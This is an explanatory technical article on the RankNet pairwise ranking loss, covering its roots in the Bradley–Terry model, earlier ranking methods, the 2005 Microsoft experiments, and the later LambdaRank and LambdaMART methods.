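# RankNet: the pairwise ranking loss later used to train reward models

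## Learning from paired comparisons before 2005

RankNet is a method for training a neural network to rank items. The training data are pairs of items, each labeled with which of the two should rank higher. The trained network gives each item a numerical score, and a program can then sort any list by score. Burges, Shaked and colleagues introduced the method at Microsoft for web search in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005). Its loss function is the quantity that training tries to make small. Developers of language models now use the same formula to train reward models, which are networks that score a model's answers and are trained to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The formula is based on a statistical model from 1952, and several groups had trained rankers on pairs before Microsoft did.

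### The search problem

In 2004, Microsoft's research arm and its web search team began working together to improve the company's search results. The ranker in use at the time, The Flying Dutchman, could learn only linear combinations of its inputs. Training it took several days on a cluster, according to Microsoft's *RankNet* retrospective.

A search engine cannot examine every page on the web closely for every query. Burges explains in *Machine Learning for Industry* that fast filters first remove most of the index, for example documents that share no word with the query. For each remaining document, the engine computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that each measure one aspect of the match between the query and the document. One number might record whether the title contains a query word. The ranker then applies a scorer, which is any function that turns this list into a single score,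 and the engine shows the documents in order of score.

To learn a scorer from data, the engine's developers need examples that people have judged. Burges and colleagues had 17,004 queries from the US market, up to 1,000 documents for each, and 569 features per document, drawn from the title, the body, the URL and the text of links pointing to the page. Judges had rated some of the documents from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent one), but most had no rating, including about 99 in 100 in the test data. At Yahoo, professional editors graded documents as perfect, excellent, good, fair or bad, and Yahoo stored these grades as the integers 4 down to 0 (Chapelle and Chang, 2011, *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*). In the larger of Yahoo's two public datasets, half of the grades were "fair" and fewer than 2% were "perfect".

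In search, only the order of documents within a query matters. A page about tax forms and a page about pork recipes answer different queries, so it makes no difference which has the higher score. A document's relevance grade also depends on the query. Training data for search are therefore grouped by query, and a method that learns from pairs takes both documents in a pair from the same group.

### Scoring a ranked list

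The standard yardstick is NDCG, normalized discounted cumulative gain, which weights the top of the list most heavily. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives the usual form. Let l_i be the label of the document in position i, and let T be the last position that counts. Then

DCG = sum over i = 1, …, T of (2^(l_i) − 1) / log(1 + i)

NDCG = DCG / (the highest DCG that any ordering of the same documents attains)

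The gain in the numerator roughly doubles with each grade, and the discount in the denominator grows with depth. Dividing by the best attainable value puts every query on a scale from 0 to 1 and cancels the base of the logarithm. Researchers compute the measure for each query and then average, so no single badly ranked query can dominate the result, as Liu (2009) points out in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*.

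If three documents have labels 3, 2 and 0, the best order gives a DCG of 7/1 + 3/1.585 + 0 = 8.89, using logarithms to base 2. A scorer that swaps the top two documents gets a DCG of 3 + 7/1.585 + 0 = 7.42 and an NDCG of 0.83. A scorer that swaps the bottom two gets a DCG of 7 + 0 + 3/2 = 8.5 and an NDCG of 0.96. Each scorer puts one pair in the wrong order, but the mistake at the top lowers DCG by about four times as much.

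NDCG is awkward to train on directly because it depends on the order of the documents, so small changes in their scores have no effect on it until two documents swap places and its value jumps. The methods below each train on a different, smoother substitute.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians had studied pairwise judgments long before search engines existed, often because people find them easier to give than absolute ones. Ralph Bradley came to the subject through taste testing, where a judge who samples many items in a row tires. In 1952 Bradley and Milton Terry proposed giving each item i a positive number p_i, its worth, such that

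P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item with three times the worth of its rival has a three in four chance of winning a comparison. Multiplying every worth by the same constant does not change these probabilities, so Bradley and Terry fixed the scale by making the worths add up to 1.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with fitted worths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The model predicts that the second version beats the first with probability 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108), or about 0.83. In the test it won 112 times out of 140, or 0.80. The tasters never compared the third version with the fourth, but the model still predicts that the third would win about 62% of the time. The model's main attraction is that it can place all the items on one scale from a few comparisons per item, as long as the comparisons link them together.

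The form that matters for neural networks comes from writing each worth as an exponential, p_i = e^(s_i), where the score s_i can be any real number. Substituting gives

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

and dividing top and bottom by e^(s_i) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference s_i − s_j. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as s_i − s_j grows. Adding a constant c to every score leaves every probability unchanged, because c cancels in the difference (s_i + c) − (s_j + c). The scores therefore have no natural zero. This is harmless in search, since adding a constant to all the scores for one query does not change their order.

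Describing each item by a single number is a strong assumption, and it can fail. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer testing well, and that when it did not, one or more items often had some characteristic that the others lacked. The assumption can also fail when judges have conflicting tastes, because a single set of worths averages them. In a small example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, each judging every pair five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second chose it in seven of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, which looks like near-indifference even though both judges had clear preferences.

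The formula has several independent origins. Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with what seems to be the first version, for chess players, in 1929, and lists an independent rediscovery by Ford in 1957. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews the separate arguments that lead to the formula and adds another, which derives it as the simplest model that meets certain plausible constraints. A shared formula alone is therefore weak evidence that a later paper took it from an earlier one. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve, and Bradley found that the two give very similar results in practice.

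### From worths to a trained scorer

Bradley and Terry estimated a separate worth for each item. That works for four versions of a product, but a search engine must score documents that no judge has compared. It needs a function that computes a document's score s from its feature vector, using weights (adjustable numbers) learned during training.

Cross-entropy measures how far a predicted probability P lies from a target probability P̄:

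C = −P̄ log P − (1 − P̄) log(1 − P)

With a target of 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. For any target, the loss is lowest when P equals P̄. Minimizing the total cross-entropy over a set of recorded choices is the same as maximizing the likelihood of those choices, which is how Bradley and Terry fitted their worths.

Gradient descent lowers the cost by repeatedly replacing each weight w with w − η ∂C/∂w, where η is a small step size and the derivative measures how the cost changes with that weight.

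### Earlier ways to learn a ranking

The obvious way to train a scorer on graded documents is to have it predict the grade, and RankProp refines that idea for neural networks. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell presented it in 1995, in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, for ranking pneumonia patients by risk so that doctors could treat the most endangered first. The method alternates between fitting the network to a set of target values by least squares and adjusting the targets to reflect the order that the network now produces. Caruana and colleagues reported that RankProp, together with a second technique, improved accuracy on the pneumonia problem by 10 to 50%. RankProp learns from single items, which keeps the computation needed for training low. Burges and colleagues objected that nobody knew under what conditions the alternation converges and that the result is not a probabilistic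 model.

Ordinal regression treats grades as ordered categories with no fixed distance between them. *Pranking with Ranking*, by Crammer and Singer, presents a fast ordinal regression algorithm called PRank. It keeps a weight vector w and a set of increasing thresholds that divide the number line into one interval per grade. It reads one rated item at a time, computes the score w·x from the item's feature vector x, and predicts the grade whose interval contains that score. After a mistake, it adjusts w and the thresholds that are on the wrong side of the score. For example, if an item of grade 4 lands in the interval for grade 1, three thresholds that should be below its score are above it, so PRank lowers each of them by 1 and adds 3x to w.

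Crammer and Singer tested PRank on film ratings, where the thresholds are useful because the goal is to predict which rating a viewer will give. A search engine's user sees only the order of the results, so the engine doesn't need to predict ratings. Burges and colleagues therefore considered learning the boundary between "good" and "excellent" an unnecessarily hard problem, and their method omitted it.

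Crammer and Singer argued that training on pairs takes far longer, because n items make on the order of n² pairs. This is true of unrestricted pairs, but it matters much less in search, where pairs form only between documents with different grades for the same query. The training set of Burges and colleagues held 384,314 feature vectors. Unrestricted pairing would have made about 74 billion pairs, but the actual number was 3,464,289, or roughly nine for each vector.

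The closest relative among the ordinal methods already worked on pairs. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, showed that getting the order of graded items right amounts to classifying pairs of them. With a linear scorer, the lead of one item over another is w·x_i − w·x_j, which equals w·(x_i − x_j), so a pair can enter training as a single vector of feature differences. Herbrich and colleagues then applied the support vector machine, a method that looks for the widest possible gap between two classes. For each pair in which i should rank above j they required

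w·(x_i − x_j) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0

and they minimized the squared length of w plus a constant times the sum of the ξ's. Write t for the lead, s_i − s_j. The smallest ξ that satisfies the requirement is max(0, 1 − t), an expression known as the hinge loss. It is zero once the better item leads by at least 1, and below that it rises in a straight line. Later writers call the method the ranking SVM.

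Burges and colleagues built on the pairwise idea but objected that rank boundaries "play a critical role during training". They cited *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (1999), a companion chapter to Herbrich and colleagues' conference paper. The objection applies better to PRank than to the conference version of the method, which learns the weight vector w from the pairs alone and only afterwards places each boundary midway between the closest items of neighboring grades. Someone who wants only a sorted list can skip placing the boundaries.

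The other objections to the ranking SVM are stronger. Support vector machines with nonlinear scorers tend to score new items slowly, and a search engine has only a fraction of a second to respond. The evidence from search was also small in scale, since Herbrich and colleagues' retrieval experiment used 107 documents for one medical query. And the hinge loss does not give a probability that one item in a pair should rank above the other. Burges and colleagues wanted one because they considered preferences more subjective than class labels, and they suggested measuring it by having several people judge the same pair. They did not test the ranking SVM themselves because PRank had already beaten it in published comparisons. They compared RankNet with PRank and RankProp instead, and RankNet scored higher than both.

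RankBoost, which Yoav Freund and colleagues published in full in 2003, also learns from pairs. Boosting builds a strong predictor by adding up many weak ones, giving more weight to the training examples that the sum so far gets wrong. The weak predictors in Freund's experiments were decision stumps, rules that compare one feature with one cutoff. Burges and colleagues did not criticize RankBoost. They called it closer in spirit to their own work than the ordinal methods, because it learns preferences directly, and left for later the question of how it would perform with their loss.

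An even earlier system, from the late 1980s, was closer to RankNet's design than any of these. Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* describes a neural network trained to choose backgammon moves. Tesauro argued that experts do not naturally score every legal move, but that it is easy to record which move they pick, and each pick implies that the chosen position is better than every alternative. The network had two halves with matching weights, each of which reduced one board position to a single number. Their connections to the output had opposite signs, so the output depended on the difference between the two numbers. As a result, swapping the positions exactly reversed the network's preference, and it could never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

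On the largest and hardest class of positions, the network agreed with the expert's choice 65% of the time. Tesauro's earlier network, which was trained to score individual moves, agreed 58% of the time and had about 8,000 weights, compared with 300 in the newer one. Tesauro trained the newer network's output towards 1 or 0 and did not interpret it as a probability. Burges and colleagues do not cite Tesauro's paper.

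## The RankNet paper of 2005

Burges and colleagues built RankNet from existing parts: a neural network that scores one document at a time, the logistic function, and cross-entropy. They cited a 1988 paper on neural networks by Baum and Wilczek for their use of the logistic function. They mentioned Bradley and Terry's model only after deriving the loss, to explain how theirs differed.

### The loss for one pair

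Take two documents that the search engine found for the same query, with feature vectors x_i and x_j. The network computes their scores, s_i = f(x_i) and s_j = f(x_j). Only the lead t = s_i − s_j enters the loss. The logistic function converts it into a predicted probability that i should rank above j:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) = e^t / (1 + e^t)

The training data supply a target probability P̄ for the same event. Since log P = t − log(1 + e^t) and log(1 − P) = −log(1 + e^t), the cross-entropy between the two simplifies to

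C = −P̄t + log(1 + e^t)

When the judges' grades put i above j, the target is 1 and the loss becomes

C = log(1 + e^t) − t = log(1 + e^(−t))

This is the pairwise logistic loss. For any target, its derivative with respect to t is P − P̄. The lead rises with s_i and falls with s_j, so

∂C/∂s_i = P − P̄ and ∂C/∂s_j = P̄ − P

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes s_i by P̄ − P, the target minus the prediction, and pushes s_j equally in the opposite direction.

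Suppose the preferred document scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. The lead is −1, so P = 1/(1 + e) = 0.269 and the loss is log(1 + e) = 1.313. The preferred document's score gets a push of 1 − 0.269 = +0.731, and the other's a push of −0.731. Other leads give these values, again with a target of 1:

| Lead of the preferred document | Predicted probability | Loss | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
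| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The pairwise logistic loss grows almost linearly on badly misordered pairs, and its gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Burges and colleagues expected this to make training more robust to noisy labels than a quadratic loss. With the quadratic loss (1 − t)², where t is the score difference, the gradient would have magnitude 12 at t = −5, so a single mislabeled pair could outweigh many correct ones. Unlike the ranking SVM's hinge loss, the pairwise logistic loss never reaches zero.

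### One network, two documents

Training changes the network's weights, and the scores move as a result. For any weight w, the chain rule gives

∂C/∂w = (P − P̄)(∂s_i/∂w − ∂s_j/∂w)

Both documents go through the same network, so each weight affects both scores. The program runs each document through the network in turn, stores the intermediate values, and then computes one update from both. This is a small change to backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's derivatives layer by layer. Burges and colleagues compared the method to Siamese networks, which also apply one set of weights to two inputs and which Bromley and colleagues had used to verify signatures.

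The update is easiest to follow for a linear scorer, s = w·x, where ∂s/∂w is x and each step adds η(P̄ − P)(x_i − x_j) to w. This is logistic regression on the feature differences that the ranking SVM also uses. If x_i = (1, 0), x_j = (0, 1) and w = (0.5, 1.5), the scores are those of the worked example. A step with η = 0.1 changes w to (0.573, 1.427), which raises the lead from −1 to −0.854 and lowers the loss from 1.313 to 1.209.

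RankNet uses pairs of documents only during training. Burges and colleagues ruled out a network that takes two documents as input because comparing every pair would be too slow for many applications. For example, a query with 1,000 documents has 499,500 pairs.

According to Burges, the first implementation updated the weights after every pair. A later reorganization of the calculation made training much faster.

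### Ties and measured targets

When the target lies strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at a finite lead, t = log(P̄ / (1 − P̄)). If three out of four judges prefer document i, the target is 0.75 and the best lead is log 3, or about 1.10. If the lead grows beyond that, training pushes the scores back toward each other.

For a tie, the target is 1/2, and the loss is symmetric around a score difference of zero, where it reaches its minimum of log 2 = 0.693. The average loss therefore can't fall below 0.693 times the share of ties. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes networks trained on people's comparisons of short video game clips, where the share of "indifferent" labels varied considerably from game to game. A raw loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

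A target of 1/2 pulls two scores together, but the model still has no way to predict a tie, because its two probabilities always add up to 1. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, discuss the same device in sports ratings, where it amounts to counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. They note that this violates the model's statistical assumptions but can work well when the goal is to estimate strengths rather than probabilities. Davidson's 1970 extension makes the tie a third outcome, with probability

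ν√(p_i p_j) / (p_i + p_j + ν√(p_i p_j))

where ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, two equal items win, lose and tie a third of the time each. A search engine needs only the order of the documents, so the simpler treatment is enough.

### Combining probabilities

Leads add up. If A leads B by 0.405 and B leads C by 0.405, then A leads C by 0.81. In terms of probabilities, this means that odds multiply. A target of 0.6 for A over B corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, and so does a target of 0.6 for B over C. The odds for A over C must then be 2.25 to 1, a probability of 2.25/3.25 = 0.692. The general formula is

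P̄_ik = P̄_ij P̄_jk / (1 + 2P̄_ij P̄_jk − P̄_ij − P̄_jk)

Burges and colleagues used this to prove that, for items arranged in any order, the targets for adjacent pairs determine the target for every other pair. With five documents, the four adjacent targets determine the targets for all ten pairs. The proof converts each adjacent target to a lead, adds the leads between the two items in question and converts the sum back to a target. If every adjacent target is 0.6, the odds for the first document over the fifth are 1.5⁴, or about 5.06 to 1, a probability of 0.835.

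The paper states the theorem for all targets from 0 to 1 inclusive, but the theorem has to exclude any chain that contains both a 1 and a 0. For example, if the target is 1 for A over B and 0 for B over C, the formula gives 0/0 for A over C. Both A and C are certain to beat B, which doesn't determine their order.

### Is RankNet less restrictive than Bradley–Terry?

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) derives the same combining formula from the Bradley–Terry model. Burges and colleagues, however, presented their model as more general. They noted that an item's worth could be written as a constant times e^(s_i), but called the assumption that such worths exist "overly restrictive for our needs". Their example was a ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 1. No set of worths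 can reproduce this ranking, because B's worth would have to be 0 for A to beat it with certainty, and then B could not beat C.

The example is correct, but RankNet's predictions have the same limitation. The logistic function reaches 1 only at an infinite score difference, so no finite scores reproduce the certain ranking. Both models can approximate it arbitrarily closely. For example, worths of 1, 0.001 and 0.000001, which correspond to scores of 0, −6.9 and −13.8, give each adjacent win a probability of 0.999. Setting p_i = e^(s_i) converts any finite scores into worths that give the same probabilities, so RankNet's predictions always have the Bradley–Terry form. *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (Song, 2018) calls RankNet's probability the Bradley–Terry model.

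RankNet differs from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model mainly in computing its scores from features. Its only added flexibility is in its targets, which can include probabilities of 0 or 1 and sets of preferences that no scores would fit. This is a small change, because Bradley and Terry fitted their worths to individual wins and losses, and each win is in effect a target of 1.

### Cyclic preferences

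Burges and colleagues allowed the training pairs to contradict one another. A judge comparing items directly might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle cannot arise within a query if the pairs are derived from grades.

The three leads around a cycle add up to zero, so raising one lowers at least one of the others. If each pair appears equally often, the total loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which makes every predicted probability 1/2. Spearing and colleagues give the example of three players, one who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors. Equal scores fairly summarize the players' overall skill, but a prediction of 1/2 is wrong for every match because each result is certain.

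When preferences form a cycle, comparing some pairs more often than others produces a ranking where none exists. Suppose rock meets scissors twice while the other two pairs meet once each. Minimizing the total loss scores rock 0.42 above paper and paper 0.42 above scissors. The fitted model then gives rock a 60% chance of beating paper, although paper always wins.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, in general, training finds the scores whose Bradley–Terry probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When every pair appears equally often and each item has its own free score, the fitted scores rank items by the number of comparisons each won. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this and credits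 the theorem to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

### Why certain targets push scores apart

With a target of 1, the push is 1 − P, which is positive at every finite lead. A larger lead always lowers the loss, so a single pair whose scores can vary freely has no best lead. Butler and Whelan explain that Ford showed in 1957 that a set of comparisons has finite best scores unless the items split into two groups, one of which won every comparison between them. Graded documents always split this way, because those with the top grade beat all the rest.

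Small samples can cause the same problem. In an example from *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), an option with a true reward of 0 happens to win its only comparison, so its best-fitting reward is infinite.

In practice the lead grows slowly. At a large lead t, the gradient has a size of about e^(−t), so each further unit of lead takes nearly three times as many steps as the one before. Growth is also limited when a network scores many documents with the same weights and cannot order every training pair correctly, because scaling up all the scores raises the loss on the pairs it gets wrong.

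*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss increases the size of the weights without limit, while their direction approaches that of the support vector machine with the widest margin. Applied to feature differences, this means that if a linear scorer can order every pair correctly, a linear RankNet trained for long enough would sort documents as the ranking SVM does.

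### Experiments on artificial data

Burges and colleagues first tried RankNet on artificial data with a known answer. They drew random vectors of 50 numbers between −1 and 1 and graded them with two functions. One was a neural network with random weights and ten hidden units (the nodes between input and output). They divided the network's outputs into six grades. The other function averaged random linear, quadratic and cubic functions. They grouped the vectors into 1,000 simulated queries of 50 vectors each and kept 100 queries for validation and 100 for testing.

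As a check, they trained a network with the same architecture as the one that had produced the grades. It learned to order all 20,382 pairs drawn from 1,000 training vectors without error.

They then compared a linear RankNet with a two-layer one that had five hidden units. On the random-network grades, with 12,500 training vectors, the two-layer version ordered 97.67% of test pairs correctly and the linear version 90.06%. With 100 training vectors, the two versions performed almost equally (82.29% and 82.39%). On the polynomial grades, the hidden layer hardly helped at any training set size. With 12,500 vectors, the two versions reached 69.27% and 69.00%, where guessing would give 50%.

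Burges and colleagues also used the polynomial data to test the effect of training on ties. They trained the network, now with ten hidden units, first only on pairs with different grades, and then also on tied pairs with a target of 1/2. With 5,000 vectors, including ties raised the number of pairs from 101,858 to 122,500. The results were 0.690 without ties and 0.688 with them, and the differences at smaller sizes were just as slight. The published table labels these figures as pairwise error, but they must be the fraction of pairs in the correct order, because they rise as the training set grows and closely match the accuracies on the same function in the earlier experiment. The researchers concluded that, for this kind of data at least, training on ties made little difference.

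### Experiments on web search data

The main experiment used 11,336 of the 17,004 queries for training and 2,834 each for validation and testing. Many of the 569 features were counts, and the experiment used their logarithms instead to reduce the range.

Microsoft had collected the ratings to evaluate top-ranked results, so some documents with the lowest rating were still quite relevant. Burges and colleagues therefore added randomly chosen unrated documents as examples of low relevance. They used as many as would fit in memory, which was 2% of those available. This produced the training set of 3.46 million pairs.

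The researchers measured NDCG over the top 15 results. They trained each method for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on a single 3 GHz machine and kept the version that did best on the validation queries. The reported ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | NDCG at 15 on test queries | Time for 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 ± 0.010 | 5 h 51 min |
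| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 ± 0.010 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankProp, one layer | 0.460 ± 0.011 | 23 min |
| PRank, average of many models | 0.454 ± 0.011 | 10 h 23 min |
| PRank, linear | 0.412 ± 0.010 | 11 min |
| PRank, quadratic | 0.327 ± 0.011 | 39 h 52 min |

The one-layer results are the best evidence for the loss itself, because one-layer RankNet, one-layer RankProp and linear PRank all score documents with a weighted sum of the features. RankNet beat linear PRank by 0.065 but RankProp by only 0.017, and the confidence intervals for RankNet and RankProp overlapped slightly.

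The evidence that the hidden layer helped is weaker. The layer raised the score by 0.011, which was not significant at the 5% level, and a rank test could reject equality only at the 16% level. The one-layer network scored 0.479 on the training queries, almost the same as on the test queries, so it had probably learned as much as a linear scorer could. The two-layer network scored 0.500 on the training queries, and Burges and colleagues thought more data might still improve it.

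All the scores look low partly because few of the test documents had ratings. A ranker lost credit when it placed a relevant but unrated document near the top, because this pushed rated documents down. NDCG does not measure the share of correct answers, though Linden (2005), in *MSN Search and Learning to Rank*, read the scores as an accuracy of under 50% and thought them mediocre.

### First use at Microsoft

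RankNet was running in MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine at the time, by 21 June 2005, when Linden wrote about it. In MSN Search's *Local, Relevance, and Japan!*, general manager Ken Moss announced that a neural net called RankNet had replaced the ranker from the engine's February launch, which "had some flaws". Moss reported better relevance, especially in Japan, but gave a few example queries as evidence rather than measurements. Linden was surprised to see a neural network in such a large search system. In a Microsoft news article ten years later, Burges recalled thinking that no other researchers were using neural networks for search ranking at the time.

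Burges has several times compared RankNet's training time on one machine with the days of cluster time that The Flying Dutchman needed, but the figure for RankNet varies. It is "a couple of hours" in Microsoft's retrospective, "about an hour" in Burges's *Machine Learning for Industry*, and one day in the news article. The 2005 timings fit the shorter figures, since the best two-layer network appeared at epoch 22 of 100, which would have taken about 77 minutes to reach.

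The retrospective attributes RankNet's better relevance to its ability to learn nonlinear functions, which The Flying Dutchman lacked. The published experiments give this explanation little support, since the hidden layer's advantage was small and the comparison did not include The Flying Dutchman. In *Machine Learning for Industry*, Burges instead says RankNet's main contribution was faster experimentation with more data, which fits the reported drop in training time from days to hours.

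## LambdaRank and LambdaMART, from 2006

RankNet's loss depends on the score difference within a pair and ignores where the two documents stand in the list. Training can therefore reduce the number of misordered pairs while making the first results worse. Burges illustrates this with a list of two relevant pages, one at the top and one below 13 irrelevant pages, which makes 13 misordered pairs. If the top page drops three places to position 4 and the lower one climbs five to position 10, the number of misordered pairs falls to 11, but NDCG also falls, from 0.77 to 0.44.

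The 2005 RankNet experiments dealt with this only after the fact, by keeping the version of the network that did best on validation queries. Gradient descent can't train on NDCG directly because NDCG is flat except where it jumps. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) introduced LambdaRank to get around this problem, and also described a much faster way to train RankNet.

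### Summing the pushes first

The first RankNet implementation ran backpropagation for every pair. A query with 100 documents can have thousands of pairs, but it has only 100 scores. Let λ_i, the lambda of document i, be the sum of the pushes on its score from all its pairs. If C is the total loss for the query, then λ_i = −∂C/∂s_i, and the chain rule gives

−∂C/∂w = sum over documents i of λ_i ∂s_i/∂w

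The program scores all the documents, computes the lambdas from the scores, and then backpropagates once per document. It still has to visit every pair, but each visit now requires one evaluation of the logistic function instead of a pass through the network.

On 1,000 web queries, this made training 5.1 times faster for a one-layer network and 8.0 times faster for a two-layer one. The gain came from regrouping the sum, since the old method was only slightly faster with one weight update per query than with one per pair. On artificial lists of 4,000 to 512,000 documents, training time now grew with list length to the power 1.185 instead of 1.943, so doubling the list multiplied the time by 2.3 instead of 3.8.

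### Weighting each pair by NDCG

Gradient descent uses the derivatives of a loss and never its value. Burges, Ragno and Le therefore skipped the loss and wrote down rules for the lambdas directly, to be applied after sorting the documents by their current scores. They tried ten rules on web search data, including some that treated documents as weights joined by springs. The best rule multiplied each RankNet push by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two documents and leaving the rest in place. For a document i that is more relevant than j, the push is

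λ_ij = |ΔNDCG_ij| / (1 + e^(s_i − s_j))

The program adds λ_ij to document i's lambda and subtracts it from document j's. (Burges's 2010 overview uses the opposite sign.) The method is listwise because the weight on a pair depends on the two documents' positions in the whole list.

Take four pages with relevance labels 0, 1, 0, 1 from the top. Swapping positions 1 and 2 would change NDCG by 0.226, and swapping positions 3 and 4 would change it by 0.043. If the score gaps are equal, LambdaRank pushes the upper pair about 5.3 times as hard as the lower one, while RankNet pushes both equally. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the lambdas over all four mixed pairs are:

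| Position | Label | Score | RankNet lambda | LambdaRank lambda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −1.684 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | +1.000 | +0.187 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.000 | −0.053 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +1.684 | +0.364 |

RankNet pushes the first irrelevant page down 1.7 times as hard as the second, and LambdaRank pushes it down 9.5 times as hard. The relevant page at the bottom still gets the largest upward push, because swapping it with the top page would change NDCG by 0.349, more than any other swap.

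Burges and colleagues compared LambdaRank with RankNet on three datasets. LambdaRank was clearly better on artificial data, and its lead was largest near the top of the list. It also scored higher on data from a commercial search engine, with 10,000 training queries and 10,000 test queries. There, a linear LambdaRank, which has no hidden layer, roughly matched a two-layer RankNet when the measure covered more of the top ten results. The third dataset had only 400 queries, from searches of an internal company network. LambdaRank's average was higher there too, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and the averages were closer with two-layer networks.

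### Are the lambdas the gradient of a loss?

An arbitrary set of pushes need not be the gradient of anything. For a smooth loss to exist, the lambdas must satisfy

∂λ_j/∂s_k = ∂λ_k/∂s_j for every pair of documents j and k

LambdaRank meets this condition while the order of the documents stays fixed, because the NDCG weights are then constants and the lambdas come from a weighted RankNet loss. The difficulty arises when two documents swap places, which makes the weights jump.

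Suppose a relevant page B is tied for first place with an irrelevant page A, and a second irrelevant page C scores one point less. Swapping B and C would change NDCG by 0.131 if the program lists A first, and by 0.5 if it lists B first. The downward push on C therefore jumps from 0.035 to 0.134 when B moves ahead of A, although C's score and position are unchanged. No continuous loss has slopes like these, because its values just before and just after B passes A would have to agree for every possible score of C, and then its slopes with respect to C's score would agree as well.

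LambdaRank could still lead to a high NDCG without being the gradient of a continuous loss. Microsoft researchers Yue and Burges tested this on trained networks in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*. They varied one weight at a time and plotted the average NDCG on the training queries. The curves were jagged with 100 queries, but with 10,000 they looked smooth from a distance and peaked very close to the weights LambdaRank had found. Yue and Burges also tried to optimize NDCG directly, estimating its slope by changing all the weights slightly at once and measuring the effect. For linear networks on web data, this method reached a test NDCG of 0.677, compared with 0.707 for LambdaRank.

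Burges describes a stricter test that moves all the weights together in random directions, since NDCG can peak along each weight separately and still rise in some other direction. If NDCG falls in all of 459 random directions, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. In *On the Local Optimality of LambdaRank*, Donmez, Svore and Burges extended LambdaRank to four ranking measures by changing only the quantity that weights each pair. These tests show that LambdaRank tends to stop at a local peak, though a higher one may exist elsewhere.

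Wang, Li and colleagues at Google (2018) gave a theoretical account of LambdaRank in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*. They treat the order of the documents as a hidden variable, and training alternates between sorting the documents by their current scores and improving the scorer on the weighted pairwise logistic loss, with the resulting NDCG weights held fixed. They show that, apart from terms that depend on the current order, this loss bounds how far NDCG can fall below its maximum, but that the bound is loose.

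Their loss is well defined, but it jumps when the order changes. In the example with pages A, B and C, it rises from 0.297 to 0.412 just as the relevant page takes first place and NDCG reaches its maximum of 1. The account therefore justifies each step between two sorts better than training as a whole. Even after *LambdaLoss*, *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) described the loss behind the method as unknown.

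Wang and colleagues also used the framework to derive new losses. One had a tighter limit but overfitted badly with large trees. On one Microsoft dataset, it reached an NDCG of 0.987 on the training queries, compared with 0.642 for the standard lambda weights with the same settings. A mixture of the new weights and the standard ones worked best, raising test NDCG from 0.507 to 0.512 on that dataset and from 0.754 to 0.757 on Yahoo's.

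### LambdaMART

LambdaMART applies the same lambdas to boosted decision trees. Researchers at Microsoft had found that boosted trees trained only to classify documents by grade ranked them better than LambdaRank's neural networks did. They suspected that trees suited the data better and that the lambdas were not the problem, so they used the lambdas to train trees. *Ranking, Boosting, and Model Adaptation* (Wu, Burges and colleagues, 2008) first described LambdaMART and reported that it was much faster than the best existing method, with comparable accuracy.

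A regression tree sends each document through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether a word count exceeds 3, until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf holds a number. MART, short for multiple additive regression trees, adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the sum so far. Each new tree models the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores, and LambdaRank supplies exactly those. Training repeats four steps:

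1. Sort the documents for each query by current score, and compute λ_i for every document in the training set.
2. Fit a tree to the lambdas by least squares, so that documents needing similar pushes end up in the same leaf.
3. Give each leaf the value (sum of λ_i) / (sum of w_i), taken over its documents.
4. Add a fraction η of the leaf's value to the score of each document in it.

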